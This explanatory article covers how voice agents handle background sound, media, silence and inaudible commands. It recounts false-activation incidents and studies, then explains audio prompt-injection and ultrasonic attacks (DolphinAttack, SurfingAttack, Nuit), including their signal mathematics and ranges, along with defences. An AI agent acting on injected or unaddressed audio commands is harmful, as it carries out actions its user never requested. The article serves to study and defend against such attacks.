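# How voice agents should treat background sound, music, silence and inaudible commands

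## What does a voice agent hear, and how does sound become an instruction?

A voice agent is an AI system that takes spoken input and can act through tools, for example by sending a message or placing an order. The phone assistants and smart speakers of the 2010s were early voice agents with a fairly short list of commands. Newer agents run on large language models and can search, fill in forms and operate other software. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as voice chat and dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the July announcement of its newest voice models.

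All of these systems start from a microphone, which picks up the user along with the television, a song, a fan, two people talking in the next room, and sometimes ultrasound. Surrounding sound means everything that reaches the microphone other than the user speaking to the agent. Some of it contains words, and some of those words have the form of a command. The software can also interpret a few sounds with no audible words as words.

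### From the air to the tool call

When a person in a kitchen says, "Siri, tell Ana I'll be ten minutes late," the microphone turns the changing air pressure into a voltage, and a converter turns the voltage into a stream of numbers. Google's *Live API capabilities guide*, which tells developers how to connect their apps to the Gemini voice models, gives the native input rate as 16,000 numbers a second, and its sample code lists a single channel as a requirement. A device with several microphones can compare their signals to estimate where a voice came from. Once the recording is reduced to one channel, later software can't make that comparison and has only indirect hints of distance, such as loudness and echo.

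A front end then removes the agent's own voice coming back from the loudspeaker, and voice activity detection marks where speech starts and stops. Google runs this detector by default, and so does OpenAI in its speech-to-speech sessions, according to OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)*. The detector determines only whether somebody is talking. When Google's detector registers an interruption, the server cancels the reply in progress and discards any pending tool calls. A loud enough voice from the television could therefore, in principle, stop a task the user wanted.

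Phones and smart speakers also use a wake word, a phrase such as "Hey Siri" that opens the exchange. A small program on the device listens for it all the time. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), a study of smart speakers that react to the wrong words, found that the program for the wake word "Computer" on an Amazon Echo took up less than 2 megabytes. The speaker sends sound to the company's servers only after that program detects a match. Apple describes a longer process for Siri. A low-power detector scores each slice of sound against 23 categories: 21 for the sounds of the trigger phrase, one for silence and one for background. A larger model then rechecks possible matches. On personal devices, another model compares the voice with the owner's recordings from set-up, and a last stage analyzes the whole utterance and can override the first. Apple needs these checks because "seriously"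 and "cereal" sound enough like "Siri" to set off the detector.

The wake word protects privacy, but it also works as a form of address, much like calling someone's name. According to *Progressive Voice Trigger Detection* (2020), it helps to separate speech directed at the assistant from background speech. It usually covers only one sentence. People find it tiresome to repeat, so designers let them continue without it. *Device-Directed Speech Detection for Follow-up Conversations Using Large Language Models* (Rudovic, Dighe and colleagues, 2024) treats these follow-ups as a separate problem, in which the system must judge from other evidence whether later speech is meant for it. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) describes the same arrangement as typical of production systems.

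After the wake word, a speech recogniser turns the sound into text by comparing several possible word sequences and normally passing on the most likely one. A language model receives that text with a list of the tools it may use, and returns either a reply or a tool call. A tool call is a short structured record, which might contain the tool "send message", the recipient Ana and the words to send. Ordinary software then carries out the call. *Voice Agents*, a survey of the field by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), calls the point where a provisional interpretation becomes a plan, a stored fact or an executable request the "commitment boundary". A misheard word does no harm before that point, but after it the agent may send Ana a message that nobody intended.

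### What survives in a transcript and what survives in the sound

Engineers call this arrangement of a recogniser followed by a text model a cascade. The original ChatGPT Voice was one. The transcript of the kitchen request is identical whether the owner spoke it into the phone, a guest called it from the doorway or an actor said it on television. It leaves out who spoke and from where, along with tone and overlapping voices, so the wording is the only remaining clue to the intended listener. Engineers can restore some of this information. A separate program can label which stretch of sound belongs to which speaker, for instance, but the label helps only if the language model receives it with the text. The advantage of a cascade is that it is easy to inspect. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, recommends it to those who want to store the transcript or run policy checks before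 the text agent responds.

An audio-language model takes in the sound directly. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two main ways of building one. Some models divide the sound into units from a fixed set and treat these as extra vocabulary alongside the text. Others convert acoustic measurements into the numerical space the model uses for words, which keeps more of the detail. Hybrids do both. With any of these designs, evidence about voice, distance and tone may reach the part of the system that decides what to do.

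A model that receives sound directly may still use little beyond the words. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared four such models with cascades. Three were matched with a cascade containing the same language model, so any differences in their answers had to come from how they handled sound. Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its cascade. When both misjudged the topic of a news item, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Billa also found that two of the models formed a literal transcript in their internal layers and needed it to do their tasks. On recognising emotion in television dialogue, where direct access to the voice ought to help, the three open models scored between 30% and 44%, against 52% for the strongest cascade. Noise also hurt the models more than the cascade. With babble as loud as the speech, Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 2 points ahead of that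 cascade at judging sentiment to almost 6 points behind.

Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them, but the habit of relying on the words may persist. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, a position article from November (Latif, Sandu and colleagues, 2026), still lists among the main weaknesses of audio-language models that they tend to follow the wording when it conflicts with the tone of voice.

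Zhang, Hu and Sun (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?*, point out that older systems put separate checks in front of the agent, such as the wake word or a comparison of voices. In the newer design, an audio-language model combines these checks into one choice between staying silent, answering and calling a tool. If it calls a tool because of something a guest said, an outside observer may not be able to tell whether the model misjudged the remark or did not take into account who was speaking.

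### Agents that never stop listening

Until recently, even audio-language models worked in turns. A small program waited for a pause before starting the large model, so it could mistake background noise for the end of a sentence. Full-duplex models listen and speak at the same time. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that one such model, OpenAI's GPT‑Live, has no turn detector in the audio path. Sound streams into the model throughout the session. Many times a second, the model chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or invoke a tool, and it hands longer tasks to a second model in the background. ChatGPT's desktop app already lets people control their computer this way. Other companies have been able to build on the same model since September, when OpenAI released *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1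 in the API* (2026).

This clearly improves conversation. OpenAI also reports that GPT‑Live follows the user's voice better when there is traffic or talk nearby. But a full-duplex session removes two barriers to unintended sound, the wake word before each request and the closed microphone between turns, so the model has to filter out that sound itself. The surrounding software may not help much. Many of ChatGPT's other systems, including the conversation display and parts of its safety infrastructure, still need separate messages, so a server cuts the continuous stream into turns. Uberti and Malkani describe user turns and assistant turns, and mention none for a guest or a radio.

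### Meant for the agent, or merely within earshot

Addressedness is whether the speaker meant an utterance for the agent. Text agents rarely have to consider it, because a person typing a message has to open the right window, usually under their own account, and press a key to send. Hardly anyone does that by accident, and nearby conversation doesn't end up in the message. Speech has no equivalent step, and Latif and colleagues note that most sound reaching a microphone is not meant for the agent, whereas every typed message is.

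They also give it a mathematical form. An action is right only if three things hold together: the speaker was addressing the agent, the speaker had the authority to ask, and the system recovered the words correctly. Call the probabilities of these, given the sound so far, α, σ and γ. The probability *p* that the action is what an authorised user wanted can never exceed the smallest of the three, and if they are independent given the sound,

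*p* = α × σ × γ.

A voice agent cannot assume that α and σ are 1, as a text agent in effect does. If α, σ and γ are each 0.95, *p* is only about 0.86. When the recogniser perfectly transcribes a line of television dialogue, γ is close to 1 but α is close to 0, so *p* is also close to 0, and better recognition would not raise it.

An agent that recognises its user's voice must still work out whether the user is talking to it. In some of the cases that Zhang and colleagues built into their test, one person speaks first to the agent and then to a friend. In others, the user thinks aloud and says something that sounds like a command while planning, regretting, quoting someone or being sarcastic ("oh sure, just book another flight"). The agent should not act on what the user tells the friend or on any of these remarks. Xu and colleagues stress that the speaker's authority is a separate question.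 A child may address the agent in a voice the system recognises and still have no right to order a television.

### Sound as material and sound as command

People also give their agents recordings and ask for the minutes of a meeting, a summary of a video or the name of a song. In these tasks the sound is material to work on, while in a voice chat it carries the user's instructions. Chen and colleagues note that a single input can contain both material and instructions. Suppose a colleague says in the recorded meeting, "Send the draft to the client tonight." The sentence belongs in the minutes, but an agent with access to email could also send the draft. Nothing in the sound itself shows whether the sentence is an instruction to the agent, because the user's own request is the same kind of speech and goes through the same model.

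When a third party deliberately exploits this confusion by placing instructions in material that the model processes for its user, security researchers call it indirect prompt injection. In text, the material is typically a web page or an email. For sound, Chen and colleagues list uploaded recordings, online videos and music clips, live meetings in which one participant's audio carries the instruction, and media that agents fetch on their own from web pages and chat messages. In the last case, the user may not know that the agent has played anything. A wake word doesn't protect against these attacks, because the user has already opened the session and asked the agent to process the file.

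### Four routes from surrounding sound to instruction

A command that nobody addressed to the agent can reach it in four ways. The television example comes from Latif and colleagues, and the others are equally ordinary.

| Route | What people nearby hear | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Audible speech from media or bystanders | The command itself | A character on television says "Order more milk", and the agent in the living room places the order. |
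| Inaudible command | Nothing | A phone lies on a café table. A signal above the range of human hearing reaches its microphone, and the phone starts a call. |
| Command masked by music or noise | A song, or a hiss | Someone plays a clip and asks the agent to name the song. The clip also carries an instruction that only the model picks up. |
| Words that the system invents | Silence or ordinary noise | Someone pauses while dictating a message and the dishwasher hums. The recogniser writes a sentence that nobody spoke, and it goes out with the rest. |

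Inaudible and masked commands are both hidden voice commands, sounds that a machine processes as a command while people hear noise, music or nothing. An inaudible command exploits the microphone, which can respond to frequencies that people cannot hear. A masked command usually relies on an adversarial perturbation, a small change to a signal that an attacker computes so that a model gives the output the attacker chose. In that case the microphone or file delivers the sound accurately, and the error arises in the recogniser or the audio-language model.

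Recognisers can also invent words without an attacker involved. Apple reports that its recognisers can "hallucinate" the trigger phrase because it is so common in the recordings they learned from. With audible speech, by contrast, every component may have worked as designed. The microphone picked up a real voice and the recogniser got the words right, but the agent should not have acted on them.

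### Accident, attack and misuse

The same route can be used by accident or in an attack. A newsreader may unintentionally set off a smart speaker with exactly the same words that an advertiser uses as an attack. Hidden voice commands are nearly always attacks, because somebody has to construct the signal. Invented words normally start as accidents. The distinction matters for defence because accidents depend on the ordinary mix of sounds in a home or office, while an attacker can keep trying until an attempt succeeds.

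Much of the research on attacks against audio-language models concerns users who want the model to break its own rules. Chen and colleagues class this as direct prompt injection, of which the jailbreak is the typical form. Such a user controls the whole input, including the spoken request, and has little reason to hide anything. In an indirect injection, a third party controls only the recording or the sound in the room, cannot know what the user will ask, and has to avoid being noticed by a user who may be listening. A jailbreak is meant to produce output that the provider forbids, whereas an injected command may be for a permitted action, such as forwarding an email, which a filter for harmful content would not flag.

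Teaching an agent to ignore background sound doesn't protect against a jailbreaker, who is the user and is speaking to the agent on purpose. The agent can treat third-party commands and accidental ones the same way, because the user gave no instruction in either case.

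## What has happened when assistants obeyed sounds not meant for them?

The best-known accident of this kind happened on the morning of January 5, 2017, during a news show on CW6, a San Diego television station. The show was covering a six-year-old in Texas who had talked to her parents' Amazon Echo about dollhouses, and whose family had later received a $160 dollhouse and four pounds of sugar cookies. The presenter Jim Patton remarked, "I love the little girl, saying 'Alexa ordered me a dollhouse'." According to The Register's *TV anchor says live on-air 'Alexa, order me a dollhouse'* (2017), plenty of viewers then complained that their own Echos had tried to order dollhouses.

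The broadcast probably woke some speakers, but there is no confirmed purchase, even though some later versions of the story said viewers had paid for toys they never wanted. Hackett (2017) reported in *Amazon Echo's Alexa Went Dollhouse Crazy* that the station spoke of "a handful" of attempted orders and that Patton didn't think any had gone through. A month later, the fact-checking site Snopes could not find any viewer who had received a dollhouse. Amazon told Snopes that Alexa places an order only after the customer asks for a product and then answers "yes" to a question, and the two Alexa devices Snopes tried behaved that way.

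Alexa's question is a simple example of an action gate, a separate step that decides whether a proposed action goes ahead. It was not a strong gate, because in principle a "yes" from the television would have worked as well as one from the owner. Hackett points out that Amazon had switched on voice purchasing by default, that the four-digit security code was optional and that Echos didn't distinguish between different people.

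Three months later an advertiser did the same thing on purpose. *Burger King's New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission* (Kell, 2017) describes a 15-second ad that the company released on April 12. An employee says he has too little time to list what is in a Whopper, then asks Google's assistant what the burger is. Google Home speakers and Android phones within earshot began reading out the Wikipedia entry, which anyone can edit, according to International Business Times' *Google blocks Burger King's new ad from hijacking voice-activated Google Home devices*. Nobody lost money, but Burger King had used other people's devices to lengthen its ad without their permission.

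Google changed something on its servers within three hours. After that, the speakers still lit up when the advertisement played, but they did not answer. They still answered a person in the room who asked the same question, International Business Times reported in a second article, so Google had evidently blocked the recording rather than the question itself.

According to The Register, people blamed a 2014 Xbox commercial for switching on consoles across the US and launching the game *Titanfall*. In January 2019, the comedian Stephen Colbert told Alexa on air to buy 20 bundles of paper towels with overnight shipping.

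A more recent case involved a live voice at Meta's Connect event in September 2025. A chef on stage asked his smart glasses for a sauce recipe, and the assistant skipped ahead by several steps, according to Engadget's *Meta CTO explains the cause of its embarrassing smart glasses demo failures*. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, later explained that when the chef said "hey Meta, start Live AI", the feature started on every pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses in the building. Meta had routed all of their traffic to the one development server it had meant to reserve for the demo. Weatherbed (2025), in *Meta's failed smart glasses demos had nothing to do with the Wi-Fi*, quotes his summary: "We DDoS'd ourselves, basically." (A DDoS is an attack that floods a server with requests.) The chef was entitled to give the command, but he meant it only for his own glasses. Because every unit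 of a product shares the same wake word, a command meant for one device can activate all the others in the room, and there may be hundreds.

### How often speakers wake by accident

These incidents made the news because many devices reacted at once. In 2020, two teams published studies measuring how often a single smart speaker wakes by mistake.

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, put seven smart speakers in a cabinet and played them 134 hours of Netflix shows, from 12 series with more than a million words of dialogue. They played all of it twice in the US and twice in the UK. A camera recorded each speaker's lights, and the team checked the captions to see whether anyone had said the wake word. Their most prominent figure, 0.95 false activations an hour, is a maximum from one older Echo Dot, set to the wake word "Echo", during one series, *Riverdale*.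 Over all the shows, the worst performer in the US was the speaker running Microsoft's Cortana, with 54 different false activations, or about one for every two and a half hours of television. These results replace preliminary ones that the team had put online before improving its analysis.

*Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* covered more devices and more kinds of speech. The researchers placed 11 speakers from eight makers in a soundproof room, about a metre from a loudspeaker, with a light sensor taped to each. The English material was 312 hours of television series, newscasts and speech datasets used to build recognisers. Cortana woke by mistake almost 200 times, Alexa about 100 times, Google's assistant about 20 times and Siri fewer than 10.

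The two studies disagree about Siri, so their numbers should be used carefully when comparing brands. Apple's HomePod was among the worst speakers in the study by Dubois and colleagues, with 51 false activations in 134 hours, but the best of the English-language speakers in the other study. Different shows and software versions may explain some of the difference, but the studies also counted errors differently. Dubois and colleagues counted any sound that lit up a speaker in either of two playings, and they treated "Siri" without the "Hey" as a mistake. The other team replayed each suspect clip ten times, kept only those that activated the speaker again, and excluded words related to the wake word. Many of the HomePod's errors didn't repeat reliably, so a stricter rule would remove a lot of them.

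Both teams listed what the speakers had mistaken for a wake word. Some of it sounds similar, and some of it hardly does.

| Wake word | Sounds that set it off |
|---|---|
| Alexa | "a lesson", "I care about", a car horn in *The Simpsons* |
| Computer | "commuter", "Utah", "going camping" |
| Echo | "head coach", "pickle" |
| Amazon | "life goes on", "want some water?", a ringing phone in *New Girl* |
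| OK Google or Hey Google | "OK, cool", "they're capable of" |
| Hey Siri | "a city", "they ... secretly" |
| Cortana | "Montana", "lecture on" |

The second team found only two non-speech sounds that activated an assistant, the car horn and the phone. About six hours of environmental noise without speech or music activated none. Foreign languages were more of a problem. Spanish dialogue in *Narcos* caused many of the accidental activations that Dubois and colleagues recorded, and assistants can mistake the German for "on Sunday", *am Sonntag*, which is common in weather forecasts, for "Amazon".

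A maker could not fix this with a list of banned phrases. Dubois and colleagues found that most of their false activations occurred in fewer than a quarter of the playings, and when they read the captions aloud themselves, they often couldn't reproduce the error. The particular voice, the accent, the background music and the acoustics of the cabinet all seem to matter. Makers also have to balance false activations against missed wake words. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* examined an Echo whose detector scored each possible wake word from 0 to 1 and normally accepted anything above 0.57. The threshold dropped to 0.43 while the Echo was playing music or in a call, presumably because the owner's voice is harder to pick out then, which also made false activations more likely at those times.

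After a speaker wakes, the large makers run a second check on their servers, where a bigger recogniser checks the audio for the wake word again. This let through about half of the false activations, though for Cortana only 8 of 197. If the second check finds no wake word, an Echo stops sending audio after a second or two. If it wrongly finds one, ten seconds or more of private conversation can go to the company. Both teams were mainly worried about that loss of privacy, and neither counted how often a speaker then carried out a command. Their rates are therefore a rough upper limit on accidental commands to those speakers, and are of little use for judging newer agents that need no wake word between requests.

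### Teaching a speaker to ignore an advertisement

Amazon had anticipated the broadcast problem. Its patent *Audible command filtering* (Basye and Tunstall-Pedoe, 2017) covers disregarding wake words in television and radio programmes. The US patent office granted it 12 days after the dollhouse broadcast, so Amazon must have applied well before the broadcast.

The method is acoustic fingerprinting, which music-recognition apps also use. VentureBeat summarised Amazon's account of it in 2019. The software cuts the sound into short overlapping slices and measures the energy in each frequency band of each slice, producing a grid of numbers. For each two-by-two block of the grid, it calculates whether the energy is rising or falling and records the result as a single bit. The string of bits is the fingerprint. A television's loudspeaker and the echo in a living room change the exact energies a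 good deal but change the pattern of rises and falls much less, so two copies of one recording still match.

If Amazon knows about an advertisement, it can make the fingerprint in advance and send it to Echo speakers, which don't wake when they find a match. The first-generation Echo studied in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* had room for only 50 fingerprints, and Amazon replaced about 40 of them each week, mostly with current advertisements for its own products. The researchers also saw the Echo report matches with commercials that weren't on the list, so the method sometimes produces false matches.

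Other companies can ask Amazon to fingerprint their advertisements. Amazon's *Audio Fingerprinting*, a set of instructions for advertisers, requires the final audio at least 12 business days before a television campaign starts. The three seconds on each side of the word "Alexa" must contain distinctive sound at a similar volume, because the software cannot match silence. For advertisements that play on the Echo itself, Amazon says it has no reliable way to stop the device from waking itself, and recommends leaving the wake word out.

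When Amazon hasn't received audio in advance, as with a comedian's joke, it compares requests that reach its servers at about the same time. If the same sound arrives from at least two other customers, the system treats it as a likely broadcast and can tell the devices to switch off. It also saves the sound's fingerprint to recognize repeats. Popular Science's *An 'acoustic fingerprint' should keep Alexa from waking* describes replaying Colbert's paper-towel order to an Echo Dot, which woke briefly and then turned off. Amazon estimates that this on-the-fly method stops 80 to 90 percent of devices from responding (Fortune, 2018). At that rate, if a broadcast woke a million Echos, 100,000 to 200,000 would still respond.

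All of this works only if Amazon already has the recording or hears it from several homes at once. A fingerprint identifies a particular piece of sound but doesn't show whether somebody meant it for the device. If a guest shouts an order from the hallway, someone plays a clip made for one victim, or one household watches an old film that Amazon doesn't already have, Amazon has nothing to compare the sound with. The Meta glasses show a different limit. Hundreds of devices heard the same words at the same moment, which would have been easy to detect, but the chef's own glasses were among them, so a rule that silenced every match would have silenced his too.

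Amazon has therefore also worked on telling a television from a person without having to recognise the particular recording. VentureBeat describes a system that learns what different sources sound like and compares when a sound reaches each of an Echo's microphones, since people move around a room and televisions don't. After training on 311 hours of volunteers' recordings, it recognised media sound between 8 and 37 percent better, depending on the type. This approach could in principle work for a broadcast that only one home hears, though it would not help with a guest.

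### Has anyone used hidden commands maliciously?

Burger King's advertisement is the clearest documented case of someone outside research deliberately setting off strangers' assistants, and everyone in the room could hear it. There seems to be no documented malicious use of hidden voice commands. Kingsley (2026) reviews a decade of laboratory attacks in *Hey Siri, Are You Listening to the Music or Taking Orders?*, a newsletter article from November. She concludes that advertisers have used hidden sound to track real people, but that nobody is hiding commands in songs.

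Some phone apps have been built to listen for inaudible tracking signals. In March 2016, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission warned 12 app developers whose apps appeared to contain code from the company SilverPush. The code could use a phone's microphone to detect inaudible signals in television sound and so log what the owner was watching. SilverPush said its signals weren't in US programming at the time. A year later, researchers found similar signals, known as beacons, in 4 of 35 shops in two European cities, and 234 Android apps that listened for them. Beacons work only with apps already built to listen for them, and unlike inaudible commands, they don't trick an assistant into doing anything.

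Kingsley's evidence doesn't fully support the second half of her answer. The cases she reviewed were experiments, but a successful attack might never have been recorded as a case. The victim of an inaudible command may never connect an odd call or a changed setting with a sound. An attack could also be mistaken for an ordinary false activation. Dubois and colleagues could not explain many of the false activations they observed, so a deliberate one would not have stood out. The companies have the best evidence in their server records, but they disclose little. Apple and Google both declined to tell Popular Science how they deal with broadcasts.

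There are also reasons to think such attacks have been rare. The inaudible attacks Kingsley describes needed special equipment within about five and a half feet of the phone, and a laser attack needed careful aim and a clear line of sight. The researchers behind the laser attack said they had seen no sign of malicious use. Kingsley doubts that there has been none, but she gives no example. Dubois and colleagues also found no sign of deliberate triggers in their 134 hours of television, but this is weak evidence because a Netflix drama is an unlikely place for an attack. They warn that a commercial or online video could use sound-alike phrases to wake a speaker without its owner suspecting anything.

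Until recently, attackers also had little to gain. Someone who got into a 2017 Echo could try to order a dollhouse, but somebody would still have had to say "yes" to confirm the purchase. An agent that can read email and operate a computer is a more attractive target, so the fact that there were few recorded attacks on early speakers is a poor guide to what attackers will try next.

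## Why can a microphone pick up commands that people cannot hear?

People hear sounds up to about 20,000 hertz (vibrations a second), and anything higher is ultrasound. Makers design a phone's microphone and electronics to filter out ultrasound because it isn't needed to record speech. An inaudible command gets through because the microphone slightly distorts loud ultrasound before the filter can remove it. If an attacker shapes the ultrasound in the right way, the distortion contains an ordinary voice, which the filter doesn't remove.

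### How squaring brings back a voice

An ideal microphone would produce a voltage in strict proportion to the pressure of the sound. Real microphones and their amplifiers come close, but if *s* is the incoming sound, the output is roughly

output = *A* × *s* + *B* × *s*²,

where *B* is much smaller than *A*. With ordinary speech the squared term is too weak to matter.

Two pure tones show what it does to ultrasound. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, use tones of 38,000 and 40,000 hertz, both of them silent to people. Squaring their sum multiplies one tone by the other, and the product of two waves is a pair of new waves, at the sum and the difference of the two frequencies:

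2 cos(*a*) cos(*b*) = cos(*a* + *b*) + cos(*a* − *b*).

The microphone therefore adds tones at 78,000 and 2,000 hertz. (Squaring each tone separately also gives 76,000 and 80,000 hertz.) The filter then removes everything above the audible range, as it should, but leaves the 2,000-hertz tone, which is close to the C three octaves above middle C. The recording now contains a tone that nobody in the room heard.

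To send a voice, an attacker uses a high tone whose strength rises and falls with the voice, much as an AM radio station varies the strength of a radio wave. Call the voice *v* and the high frequency *f*:

*s* = (1 + *v*) × cos(2π*ft*).

The proportional part of the output stays up near *f*, where the filter removes it. The squared part contains (1 + *v*)² × cos²(2π*ft*). Since cos² swings between 0 and 1 with an average of ½, the filter leaves

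*B*/2 × (1 + 2*v* + *v*²).

The 1 is a constant and makes no sound. The 2*v* is the voice, now at its normal pitch. The *v*² is distortion, which is usually too weak to stop a speech recogniser from working. Some defences look for this distortion.

Every upward swing of a high tone comes with an equal downward swing, so in a perfectly proportional microphone they average to zero. Squaring makes both swings positive, so their average rises and falls with the strength of the tone, which the attacker has varied to follow a voice.

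The squaring also limits the range. If the ultrasound reaches the microphone at half the pressure, the hidden voice drops to a quarter, so it fades with distance much faster than an audible voice. An attacker can compensate by playing the ultrasound louder, but loudspeakers have the same flaw as microphones. Roy and colleagues point out that a loudspeaker driven hard enough produces its own copy of the command, which people nearby can hear.

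### DolphinAttack

*DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) is the central study of inaudible commands. It tested 16 kinds of device and seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now, Alexa and Cortana. The devices included phones, a watch, laptops, an Amazon Echo and an Audi car. The study tested separately whether ultrasound could wake a sleeping assistant and whether an assistant that was already awake would transcribe every word of an inaudible command correctly.

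Nearly all the devices were vulnerable. The team got an iPhone to start a FaceTime video call, which would let an attacker listen to the room, and a phone to switch to airplane mode, which would disconnect it from its network. They also got an Echo to play music and the Audi's navigation system to accept their instructions.

The range varied enormously, even between phones that ran the same assistant.

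| Device | Greatest distance at which it transcribed the command |
|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | 175 cm |
| Amazon Echo | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | 111 cm |
| Galaxy S6 Edge | 36 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | 18 cm |
| Audi Q3 | 10 cm |
| Nexus 5X | 6 cm |
| iPhone 6 Plus | Never, though it woke at 2 cm |

Since the iPhones all ran Siri, most of the variation must come from their microphones and amplifiers. Two iPhones of the same model gave similar results, so an attacker could buy the victim's model and practise on it.

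Background noise seriously interfered with commands longer than a wake phrase. An Apple Watch carried out a short command every time with recorded office noise playing, 80% of the time with café noise, and 30% of the time with street noise. The wake phrase still worked in 90% of attempts with street noise, presumably because it is short and assistants are trained to recognize it especially well. Commands containing a phone number or a web address were harder to inject than simple ones because a single wrong character makes them fail.

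An attacker also had to get past Siri's check that the wake phrase came from its owner, a simple form of speaker verification. The team trained Siri on one synthetic voice and tried to wake it with 89 others, of which 35 succeeded. Siri did not check the speaker again after waking, and the recogniser accepted a command in all 89 voices.

The distances in the table depend on the attack as much as on the device. In *Inaudible Voice Commands*, Song and Mittal (2017), who worked on the same idea in parallel, got a Nexus 5X to open its camera from 2 metres away, more than 30 times the distance Zhang and colleagues managed with that model. In a longer test, an Android phone 3 metres away carried out the command in all 50 attempts, and an Echo 2 metres away did so in 40 of 50. The range grew steadily with the power they used. According to Roy and colleagues, though, this attack achieved its range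 by becoming partly audible.

### Farther away, through tables and over ordinary loudspeakers

Roy and colleagues tried to send commands from farther away without making audible noise. They divided the signal so that the sound leaking from their loudspeakers stayed below the threshold of human hearing, and woke assistants about half the time from 24 feet (7 metres) on average. This makes an attack from outside a house conceivable. The team succeeded through open windows but failed with the doors and windows closed, because glass and walls weaken ultrasound too much, at least at the power they had.

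Sound also travels through solids. In *SurfingAttack*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020) sent ultrasound through a tabletop into phones lying on it. The attack worked at 30 feet on a metal table, the longest they could get. Clutter on the table made no difference and loud conversation made little, because the ultrasound travels through the table rather than the air. The range was under 50 centimetres on fibreboard, and the attack failed on a plastic table.

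The attack worked on 15 of 17 phones. The two exceptions, a Huawei Mate 9 and a Samsung Galaxy Note 10+, both have curved backs. To find out whether software was protecting the Samsung, the team installed the same operating system on it and on a phone they had already attacked successfully. The attack still failed on the Samsung, so its body was probably damping the vibrations.

More worryingly, Yan and colleagues could hold a conversation with the assistant, whereas earlier attacks could only send commands. They hid a microphone under the table to pick up its answers and turned the phone's volume down until the replies disappeared into the background noise. Then they had the assistant read out a text message containing a login passcode. In another demonstration, they phoned one of the owner's friends and spoke in an imitation of the owner's voice. Five volunteers who weren't looking at their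 screens noticed nothing. However, the attacker must hide equipment under the right table beforehand, and dictation was unreliable because the words of people talking near the phone almost always ended up in the attacker's text message.

*Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)* (Xia, Chen and Xu, 2023) describes an attack that works without the attacker being near the victim. The attack uses frequencies at the very top of the hearing range, which adults hear poorly but ordinary loudspeakers can still play. A website, video or app can therefore play the command through the victim's own equipment. The command can target the device playing it or a second device nearby.

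The second version worked on 16 of the 17 devices, and the first on only 10. In the first version, the attack plays through the device's own loudspeaker, which the device mutes or turns down as soon as it detects the wake word, so the whole command has to fit into about three quarters of a second. Most of the assistants would also have answered aloud and given the attack away. The team could silence the reply without silencing the attack only on the three newer iPhones. The team also recommends placing the command in a silent stretch of the audio, because music would drown it out. Whether a command is inaudible also depends on who is listening. The DolphinAttack team avoided frequencies just under 20,000 hertz because children can hear them.

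### Why makers don't simply fix the microphone

The most direct defence is a microphone that doesn't respond to ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues recommended this and gave the iPhone 6 Plus as an example that resists well, though they did not explain why it does. Both versions of the near-ultrasound attack later failed on that phone too.

Xia and colleagues found the reason by playing high tones to an iPhone 6 Plus and an iPhone X at increasing volume. The older phone has a lower-gain amplifier, which boosts the signal less. Its output stayed proportional to the input up to a level about 40 decibels higher than the iPhone X's did, so there was hardly any squared term to exploit. But the older phone was also worse at picking up quiet speech. A soft voice played from half a metre away woke it 10% of the time and the iPhone X every time. Xia and colleagues suspect that this is why Apple used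 a more sensitive amplifier in later models, which would mean that the same change improved the assistant and made it more vulnerable.

A filter in front of the amplifier would avoid that trade-off, since it could remove the ultrasound before anything squares it. *MetaGuardian* (2025), which proposes protecting voice assistants with specially structured materials, says such filters can help, but that modifying commercial microphones or adding external filters is difficult in practice. Roy and colleagues suggest adding a second microphone that detects ultrasound in the air. Like the filter, this is an option for new products but wouldn't protect the ones people already own.

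### Traces in the recording

Software can instead look for the leftover *v*² term. Because a squared number is never negative, this term pushes the recorded wave towards one side. It also adds energy below 50 hertz, where human speech has almost none, and that energy rises and falls with the voice. Fans and air conditioners also produce low rumble, but their rumble doesn't change with the speech.

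Roy and colleagues combined these three signs in a detector and tested it on 12 hours of recordings. It caught 98% of the attacks, and 97% of its alarms were correct. An attacker can add noise to hide the link between the rumble and the voice, but that noise raises the energy below 50 hertz. The detector still worked against several such attempts, though the team could not prove that it always would.

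The 97% figure would be much lower in a home, where real attacks are so rare that nearly every alarm would be false. The recordings contained seven hours of attacks and five hours of genuine commands. If the tests kept that proportion, the figures imply that about 4% of genuine commands set off a false alarm, and an assistant that refused one request in 25 would annoy its owner.

DolphinAttack's own detector classified every test clip correctly, but there were only 14 clips, seven of them attacks. A detector that catches only two thirds of attacks would still catch all seven about once in 17 tries.

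In later work, Xia and colleagues doubt that traces are enough, arguing that a specially crafted signal, such as their own, can evade existing detectors that use one microphone. For near-ultrasound, they propose that software look for the original high tone, which survives in the recording alongside the voice it produced because their signal lies partly below the filter's cut-off. This check made no errors, but the team tested it only in a simulation because they had no access to the assistants' code. The check would also have to run on the device, because a service that receives 16,000 audio samples a second, as Google's Gemini voice models do, gets nothing above 8,000 hertz and therefore doesn't receive the high tone.

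### Comparing several microphones

*EarArray* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2021) detects hidden commands by using differences in how ultrasound and speech travel. Air absorbs ultrasound faster than speech, and obstacles block more of it. A low note in a voice has a wavelength of more than half a metre and bends easily around a smart speaker. An ultrasonic wave is less than 2 centimetres long, so the speaker keeps much of it from reaching the microphones on the far side. After the squaring, the hidden voice sounds normal in each microphone, but its loudness differs between them far more than a real voice's would.

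EarArray detected inaudible commands with 99% accuracy and identified the attacker's direction with 97.89% accuracy. These results came from custom-built microphone arrays, one shaped like a phone and one like a smart speaker. The method needs at least three microphones. Many phones have them, but the Google Home in the paper's survey had only two. Device makers would also have to build the method in, because phones generally don't let outside apps record from every microphone separately.

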